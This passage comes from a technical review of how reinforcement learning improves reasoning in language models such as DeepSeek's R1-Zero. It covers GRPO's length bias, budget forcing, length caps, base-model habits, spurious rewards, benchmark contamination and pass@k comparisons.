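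Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more thinking is often the cheaper option when a model can solve a task at all, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable because Ord read it off a few points on charts with limited labelling. Better algorithms can also change the slope considerably. In one study Epoch AI cites, an improved RL method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as GRPO, though the study used much less compute than OpenAI did.

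The cost of longer thinking may also be temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three. More broadly, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. This weakens Ord's argument about lasting costs, but it doesn't show how much of the original gain came from thinking longer.

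### A gain worth ten times the pretraining compute

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of a company's models to their benchmark scores. It then found the compute at which this curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the corresponding model without reasoning training.

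On GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about nine times as much training compute. Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic models on three science and mathematics benchmarks were mostly between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thought that the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute, so by this measure early reasoning training produced a large gain for the compute it used.

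Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with its extended thinking turned off, which let Epoch AI separate the effects of training and thinking. It attributed that version's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training and the rest of the gain to thinking. The two contributions were about equal. For a tenfold gain, each would be a factor of about 3.2, because the factors multiply.

Ord attributes much more of the gain to thinking than Epoch AI does, partly because they treat the same models differently. With extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI counts the benefit of those extra tokens as part of the gain from training, while Ord counts it as part of the gain from thinking. They also use different units, which matters because a few points near the top of an S-shaped curve can represent a very large multiple of compute.

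Both calculations assume that 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Epoch AI couldn't make the same estimate for DeepSeek, partly because it had too few models to fit a curve and partly because DeepSeek had trained V3 on some outputs from an earlier version of R1. V3 had therefore received some reasoning training indirectly, so comparing it with R1-Zero may understate what such training can do.

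The tenfold figure doesn't apply to every task. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

The length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO comes from the division by answer length in the original formula. Leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, attempt i contributes

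(1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜAᵢ

to the training objective. Lᵢ is the attempt's length in tokens, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for token t. All the ratios equal 1 before the first update on a batch, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing this by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.00116 in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but only −0.000116 in one of 5,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as much. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight. As a result, correct answers face pressure to become shorter, while wrong ones can grow.

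Liu and colleagues corrected this with a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model on MATH questions with each version. At first, answers got longer as the reward rose in both runs. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers.

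The bias therefore explains much of the late growth in that experiment, but not the early growth that came with better scores. Its effect on R1-Zero is less clear. DeepSeek's 2024 formula divides by length, but the formula that Guo and colleagues published for R1-Zero does not. If DeepSeek's private training code followed the published formula, this bias can't explain any of R1-Zero's longer answers.

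Using PPO instead of GRPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that the code of five open-source PPO implementations does, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The longer answers in the Open-Reasoner-Zero replication could have the same cause.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

Changing how long a finished model thinks is a more direct test of the value of thinking. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing, which can shorten the thinking by ending it at a chosen length and making the model answer. The method can also lengthen the thinking. When the model is about to stop, the system prevents it from doing so and adds the word "Wait", so that the model continues.

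"s1: Simple test-time scaling" first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, without any RL. Budget forcing, which makes the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop, then raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. The difference is only two problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence that forcing a model to continue makes it more accurate.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the rising curve in s1 came mainly from cutting the thinking short. A model that has to answer too early does badly, so its score rises as the limit approaches the length it would have chosen anyway. Adding "Wait" to prolong the thinking beyond that point gave erratic results, with the score going up after the fourth "Wait" and down after the fifth.

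Budget forcing adds a word to a model's output to make it continue. In tests reported in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), this made the answers of models distilled from R1 longer but less accurate in almost every case. In one example, the model had already found the right answer, but the added word led it to rework parts of the problem it had settled, and it ended with a wrong answer. These models already check their work, so an extra prompt to reconsider may just lead them to change a correct answer.

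### When more thinking lowers the score

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that is only wasteful from harmful overthinking, in which a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Simply comparing long answers with short ones can exaggerate the harm of thinking longer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) found that shorter answers were more accurate on average, but models such as R1 write more on harder problems, so shorter answers would be more accurate even if more thinking never hurt. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) avoids much of this bias by tracking how the answer to each problem changes as the model keeps thinking. Overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

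Thinking can also lower a score by leaving no room for the answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. On GSM8K and MATH-500, answering without one was at least as accurate at every limit up to 2,048 tokens. On harder tasks, thinking needed a higher limit before it became worthwhile. They describe the accuracy of a thinking model at a given limit as

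accuracy = a · F + b · (1 − F)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% when its chain of thought finishes within the length limit, 10% when the limit cuts the chain off, and 70% without thinking. Thinking then helps only if more than 75% of the chains finish in time. A model whose reasoning is sound may therefore score low under a tight limit because it runs out of space.

### RL with a limit on length

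If RL worked only by making answers longer, it would add little when answers can't get longer. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Budget Internalization* with three small models that could already reason at length. During RL on mathematics questions, they capped every attempt well below the models' normal length and gave no reward to attempts that reached the cap without an answer. They then tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems under various length limits.

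These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B with a training cap of 8,000 tokens:

| Limit during the test | Before this RL | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.3% | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| 8,000 tokens | 9.2% | 50.4% | 48.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 34.2% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| 32,000 tokens | 65.4% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| 64,000 tokens | 78.8% | 56.5% | 55.6% |

RL added about 41 points at the training cap but subtracted about 22 at the highest limit. This crossover appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three models, two caps per model and three random seeds. GRPO divides by length and Dr. GRPO does not, but they gave nearly the same results, so that division did not cause the crossover.

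Part of the gain at short lengths came from learning to finish in time. To measure this, Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the original Qwen model at 4,000 tokens and made it answer. This raised its AIME score by 8.9 points, while RL with a 4,000-token cap had raised it by 34.8, so most of the improvement on AIME came from more productive reasoning within the same length. On GPQA Diamond, forcing an answer added 56.2 points, so the original model had done badly at that limit mostly because it hadn't finished.

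The gain at equal length is much larger than the gains Ord found for Claude. But Zavidnyi and colleagues started with models that had already learned to use long chains of thought, and trained them to use shorter ones. Ord's older Claude model had little training in long reasoning, so RL could improve its score mainly by teaching it to think for longer.

RL with a token cap also left the Qwen model less able to benefit from more thinking. When researchers repeatedly added "Wait" to the answers of the version trained with a 4,000-token cap, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem but scored no higher on AIME. The main cause seems to be how training treats attempts that reach the cap. When training made the model answer at that point, so that it could still earn a reward, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens but lost the gain at 8,000. SFT on truncated reasoning produced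 a similar loss at high token limits, so the problem isn't specific to RL.

These experiments used small models and strict caps on answer length. R1-Zero's cap was much higher than its average answer length, so the cap probably had a weaker effect. Still, R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the cap, which suggests that the old cap had been limiting its accuracy. How much a model gains from extra thinking therefore depends partly on how long its answers could be during training.

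Training with a strict token cap can also save a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy. On LiveCodeBench with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token cap scored one point lower than the original, and its answers averaged 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320.

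## How much the base model already contained

RL can only reinforce text that a model already produces at least occasionally, so what R1-Zero could learn depended on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and on the text DeepSeek had used for pretraining. The common description of R1-Zero as having learned to reason without supervised reasoning data is accurate only for the training that came after pretraining. Guo and colleagues' stronger claim, that the model explored reasoning patterns "independent of human priors", is hard to defend.

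### What DeepSeek did supply

During RL, R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate, but every question came with a reference answer, a correct option or a set of tests. These labels are a form of supervision, although they cover only the result.

Guo and colleagues write that the mathematics and code in the pretraining data exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. They say this let the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and that RL then identified and improved the good ones.

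A textbook solution to the egg problem affects a model in much the same way in pretraining as in SFT, because both stages train the model to predict the next token. But in SFT a developer selects the solutions and trains on little else, while in pretraining they are scattered through trillions of tokens of other text.

Guo and colleagues left out SFT because, they argue, solutions written by people often omit reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may not explore better ways of reasoning. This argument applies only to fine-tuning on human examples, and the model could still draw on those it had learned from in pretraining.

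### Answers written by OpenAI's models

The pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from them. It says it did not deliberately add such answers during the final "cooldown" phase of pretraining, when developers often use more carefully chosen text.

These answers probably came from chat models such as GPT-4, which often solve problems step by step but seldom abandon an approach and start again. They probably did not include o1's reasoning, because the base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI then hid o1's chains of thought.

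To control for exposure to reasoning models, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is older than o1. The model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that RL can improve a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output.

The control has two gaps. DeepSeek did not report the base model's score before RL, so the size of the gain is unknown. Even with an August 2024 release date, the base model could also have been trained on answers from ordinary chat models, which had been spreading across the web since late 2022. RL still worked on Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which is a better test of the second point because Microsoft tried to remove all model-written text from its pretraining data.

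### Why DeepSeek's small models failed

The control is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's early failures to improve models of 7 and 16 billion parameters on AIME. Guo and colleagues concluded from these failures that RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and they advised other researchers to use large models.

Seven billion parameters can be enough for RL to produce a large improvement. Qwen2-Math-7B and its successor, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are both that size, but the successor improved more. Liu and colleagues trained it with RL for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs (about 216 GPU hours), which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3% with the same prompt template.

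Alibaba had specialized both models in mathematics, which probably explains much of the difference. GRPO provides no accuracy signal when the model fails a question on all 16 attempts, which happens less often with a specialized model. DeepSeek did not name its 7-billion-parameter model or describe the questions it used in those early runs, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

Model size may still matter for long reasoning. Liu and colleagues limited answers to 3,000 tokens, so their model never had to stay coherent over the tens of thousands of tokens that R1-Zero was allowed. DeepSeek's small models had trouble when their answers grew longer.

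### The habits that Llama lacked

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

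Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely changed its approach, so using a larger model would not necessarily have supplied the missing habits.

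To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before starting RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, with instructions to display particular habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. It improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the reasoning contained the habits. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30% to 35%.

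The wrong-answer result separates the form of the reasoning from its accuracy. Llama needed to try things that RL could reinforce or discourage, but the solutions it copied did not have to be correct. In the runs that began with all four habits, RL strengthened checking and changing approach but weakened the other two.

In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues added the habits through pretraining instead. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and others that mostly lacked them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After RL, the version trained on text with the habits matched Qwen, and the other improved only a little. The larger model's writing style alone can't explain the difference, because it rewrote both sets.

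These experiments cover two small models and one game that rewards trial and error. In competition mathematics, habits such as changing approach may matter less. The models in the zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues examined made large gains on MATH-500 while almost never using "wait" or similar phrases, though a model can check its work without such phrases.

### Changing the training before RL

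Mathematical knowledge matters as well as habits. Liu and colleagues applied the same RL to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B: the original, one with continued pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, and the FineMath version after further training on questions joined to their solutions.

| Starting model | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 10.0% |
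| With FineMath | 18.4% | 38.0% |
| With FineMath, then questions and solutions | 0.6% | 50.0% |

The last model started with the lowest score and finished with the highest. Liu and colleagues used R1-Zero's prompt template for all three models, and its unfamiliar format probably kept the last one from using much of the mathematical ability it already had. A model can therefore have a great deal of ability despite a low score before RL, and a large gain afterwards may partly come from recovering that ability.

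Many developers now add such material in a stage called mid-training, which follows the main part of pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully selected mix of text. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that mid-training Llama models on high-quality mathematical text improves their performance before and after RL.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, followed the effect through the training of a single model. They applied the same RL to many of the intermediate versions of OLMo-2-7B that Ai2 has published, and tested each on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early versions hardly improved even when the reward was accurate, but later ones did. Two versions that both scored 3.5% before RL reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so the starting score was again a poor predictor of how much RL could achieve.

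Mid-training also complicates the use of newer models as controls. Kou and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote "wait" at each stage of its training. The rate rose from 0.04 per thousand tokens after the main pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, in which Ai2 added reasoning traces generated by models. Mid-training counts as pretraining, so an RL run on this base model is zero-RL in the usual sense, with no SFT between pretraining and RL, but the base model has already learned to imitate reasoning traces.

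RL can still change how a model uses a habit it already had. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 partial solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic error, and let it continue. Before RL, it wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. After RL, these rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. "Wait" became a better sign of an error, although false alarms also increased.

RL can remove a habit too. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions full of sentences starting with "Wait", then trained it with GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" no longer appeared in a sample of 3 million tokens.

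### Rewards that ignore the answer

If the base model supplies most of the ability, the accuracy of the reward might matter less than it seems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward, and measured the gain on MATH-500.

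| An attempt earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 points |
| It matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 points |
| It put some answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from accurate rewards. But the starting score was unusually low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that RL should at least beat the score a model can reach with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Liu and colleagues tested this model with different prompts, which makes the comparison possible.

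| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before RL, R1-Zero's template | 0.0% |
| Before RL, Shao and colleagues' prompt | 49.4% |
| Before RL, four worked examples | 61.6% |
| Before RL, question with no template | 69.0% |
| After RL with random rewards | 70.8% |
| After RL with accurate rewards | 78.5% |

The two teams used different test settings, so small differences in the table mean little. But random rewards only raised the model's score to about the level it already reached when given the plain question, while accurate rewards added about ten more points. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had pretrained this model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make it less of a base model than its name suggests.

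In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the rise in scores under random rewards to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, updates towards and away from any piece of text should cancel out on average. But the usual clipping limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which is why Yu and colleagues loosened it in DAPO. As a result, the model drifts towards whatever it already did most often.

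Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, even though it could not run the code. After RL, it did so in over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so a shift towards code would raise the average. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, well short of the 21.4-point gain. The model must also have improved in other ways, such as by adapting to the prompt.

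The Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse, while accurate rewards still improved OLMo. They warn that a new training method can look successful on Qwen models even if its reward contains no useful information. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never reasoned in code, on two kinds of logic puzzle.

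### Test questions in the pretraining data

Qwen may also have remembered the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word. In the egg problem, a model might see that the ducks lay 16 eggs and the farmer eats 3. If it continues with the exact number she bakes with and the price of the rest, it has almost certainly seen the problem before. These are the shares of problems completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

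| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US school competition) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from these incomplete versions. It did much worse on the 2025 tests, which came out after the model, so it had almost certainly memorized many of the older problems.

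Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers concluded that the earlier gains from random rewards came from memorized questions rather than mathematical ability.

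Results on AIME support part of that conclusion. On the 2024 exam, Shao and colleagues' random rewards added 10.2 points, while accurate rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, rewards other than the accurate one changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty. A habit that helps with one may not help with the other, so the arithmetic experiment can't rule out other explanations.

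*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of contamination. Its experiments used training questions from AMC, AIME and other collections that are not in Alibaba's list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence against contamination, since the model could complete 42% of Wu and colleagues' AMC problems from memory. Clean training questions would also not rule out that the model had memorized the test.

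Mao and colleagues provide a stronger objection, because they found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They also tested the idea that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model, which produces fewer wrong attempts that could earn a reward by chance. They stored a set of attempts with random rewards and trained two versions of OLMo-2 on it, one from the end of pretraining and the other from soon after the start of mid-training. When the earlier version had written the attempts, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, while the later version's rose by 4.5. Because both versions trained on the same data, the difference had to come from the models themselves.

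The averages are less impressive than the best runs. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for nearly all of that version's average gain. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. With attempts written by the later version, the gains were spread across more runs and averaged 13.7 points. Random rewards can therefore bring out a hidden ability, but often don't, and finding the successful run requires checking its answers.

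The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since the model had no real problem to learn from, it was learning to use mathematical skills it already had.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, considers the cause of these gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping limits and models. The explanations are also compatible, since in a single run Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have remembered some test problems, adapted to the prompt and reasoned in code more often.

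### DeepSeek-V3-Base before RL

Much of this criticism applies to Qwen more than to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base and several smaller base models on 500 questions from MATH. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, as a chat model would. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models tested to answer without one, and Liu and colleagues describe it as nearly a pure base model. Formatting failures could still partly explain its low starting score on AIME, but there is no similar sign that DeepSeek had trained it on questions and answers in advance.

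They also looked for signs of reflection in the models' answers, using a list of phrases such as "check again" combined with the judgment of another language model. Nearly all the base models showed some reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The behaviour behind the "aha moment" therefore already appeared occasionally before RL, and RL made it common, much as Gandhi and colleagues saw with Qwen.

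RL also changed the model a great deal. On the same questions, the average length of a correct answer rose from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and R1-Zero correctly answered most of the questions the base model had got wrong. The base model already had the elements of long reasoning, but it did not normally produce answers like R1-Zero's.

The random-reward experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how DeepSeek-V3-Base would respond to random rewards. The clipping effect was probably weaker in R1-Zero's training if DeepSeek used a clipping limit close to 10, the value it chose for R1. R1-Zero also gained about six times as much on AIME 2024 as the 10 points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random rewards.

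Contamination is a more direct concern. The spurious gains on Qwen mostly disappeared on exams newer than the model, but R1-Zero kept its large lead over DeepSeek-V3 on the Chinese olympiad that took place after the base model's data cutoff.

The dependence on earlier reasoning traces is harder to measure. DeepSeek has not released its pretraining data, so outsiders can't count the worked solutions or the answers from OpenAI's models in it, and can't remove them and repeat the run. The experiments on Llama and OLMo make it likely that R1-Zero would have learned much less if its base model had not been trained on that material. They don't settle whether RL gave the model new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Answering that requires comparing the base model with R1-Zero over many attempts at each problem.

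## Whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to 90%, users see a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution. To test whether RL has added an ability or made an existing one reliable, researchers give both models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. If the base model catches up, RL has mainly made existing successes more frequent. If the RL model stays ahead, it can solve problems that are practically out of the base model's reach. The main studies of this kind use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't test R1-Zero.

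### How a better model can solve fewer problems

Suppose a test consists of the egg problem and a much harder one, and RL changes the model's success rates like this:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Egg problem, success rate per attempt | 40% | 95% |
| Harder problem, success rate per attempt | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 20% | 48% |
| Average pass@1024 | 98% | 55% |

With one attempt, the RL model does more than twice as well as the base model. With 1,024 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the egg problem, so they differ only on the harder one. The base model has a 95% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰²⁴), compared with 10% for the RL model.

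Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. No solution is therefore strictly impossible before RL, but RL can raise a success rate from far too low to observe to high enough to be useful. A model with a success rate of 0.29% would fail 1,024 times in a row about one time in 20, so that many failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem.

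### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models that other groups had trained. In mathematics, it compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with their zero-RL versions, including those from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and DAPO. It also tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, where RL had started from fine-tuned models.

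The RL models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

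Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
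| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the test problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points. The lack of a gain in pass@256 is more striking than the drop, which was small and depended on the algorithm. One of the six algorithms tested, REINFORCE++, kept pass@256 slightly above the base model's on all three sets of problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives an explanation for this pattern. RL can't reinforce solutions the model never finds, and training on other problems makes its answers less varied, so some of its rare successes disappear. But the loss of variety is only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still scored below the base model at large k.

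By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts allowed (k). Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while the RL methods they tested only select from those the base model already has.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Giving a model many attempts also means it can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that can narrow down the range would need far fewer guesses for the same chance.

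To address this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes get right without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining solved problems, the base model had a sound chain for five of six and the RL model for four of six.

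One base-model solution printed as correct shows how hard this judgment is. The problem gives the numbers of residents who own four kinds of objects and asks how many own all four. The model sets up a valid equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then computes 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

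*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) modifies pass@k to count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's RL-trained version of it. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which the base model can't have seen.

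The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model also soon produced sound solutions, and it was absent on Minerva. The results also depend on an 8-billion-parameter model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of its decisions by hand, but it could still be biased against one model's style.

They also show why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With many attempts per question, the average GRPO advantage is

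(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training favours sound reasoning whenever α is larger than β, even though the reward never checks a step.

This argument doesn't show that RL creates new reasoning, because a model has to produce sound attempts before training can favour them. Guessing also can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. Base models caught up with the RL-trained models in programming as well, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes every test.

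### Longer training

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. They left open whether a model trained in a much larger run could permanently overtake the base model.

Researchers at NVIDIA argued in their ProRL project that reinforcement learning could add new abilities. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, but also some loss of coverage. They suspected that earlier runs had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before the model had explored much.

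A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes such a run. The run began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, used about 136,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU hours. Whenever progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one and restarted the optimizer. The report gives average pass@1 improvements of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

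Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested two of its released models on 3,404 questions. They gave the models at least 1,024 attempts at each question, and at least 4,096 in mathematics. The first model solved 36 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 163 that the starting model did solve. The second gained 48 and lost 175. When success rates are very low, one model can solve a question and the other miss it by chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

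On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest number of attempts tested. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt (pass@1) and its starting model only 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts, so the gain there was in reliability.

Longer training can also reduce coverage. In another run that Wu and colleagues tracked, pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. By the end, the model had lost 61 problems and gained only five. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) similarly reports that some problems the base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but that losses increasingly offset these gains. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) When the researchers trained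 only on questions with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The choice of questions may therefore matter more than the length of the run.

The effect of RL also depends on the training before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL improved pass@1 but not coverage when it followed SFT on solutions to the same questions. RL applied directly to the pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. That result favours zero-RL, but base models often overtake RL-trained models only after more than 32 attempts. Meta's rising pass@16 curve for Muse Spark also covers too few attempts to rule this out.

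### Combining skills

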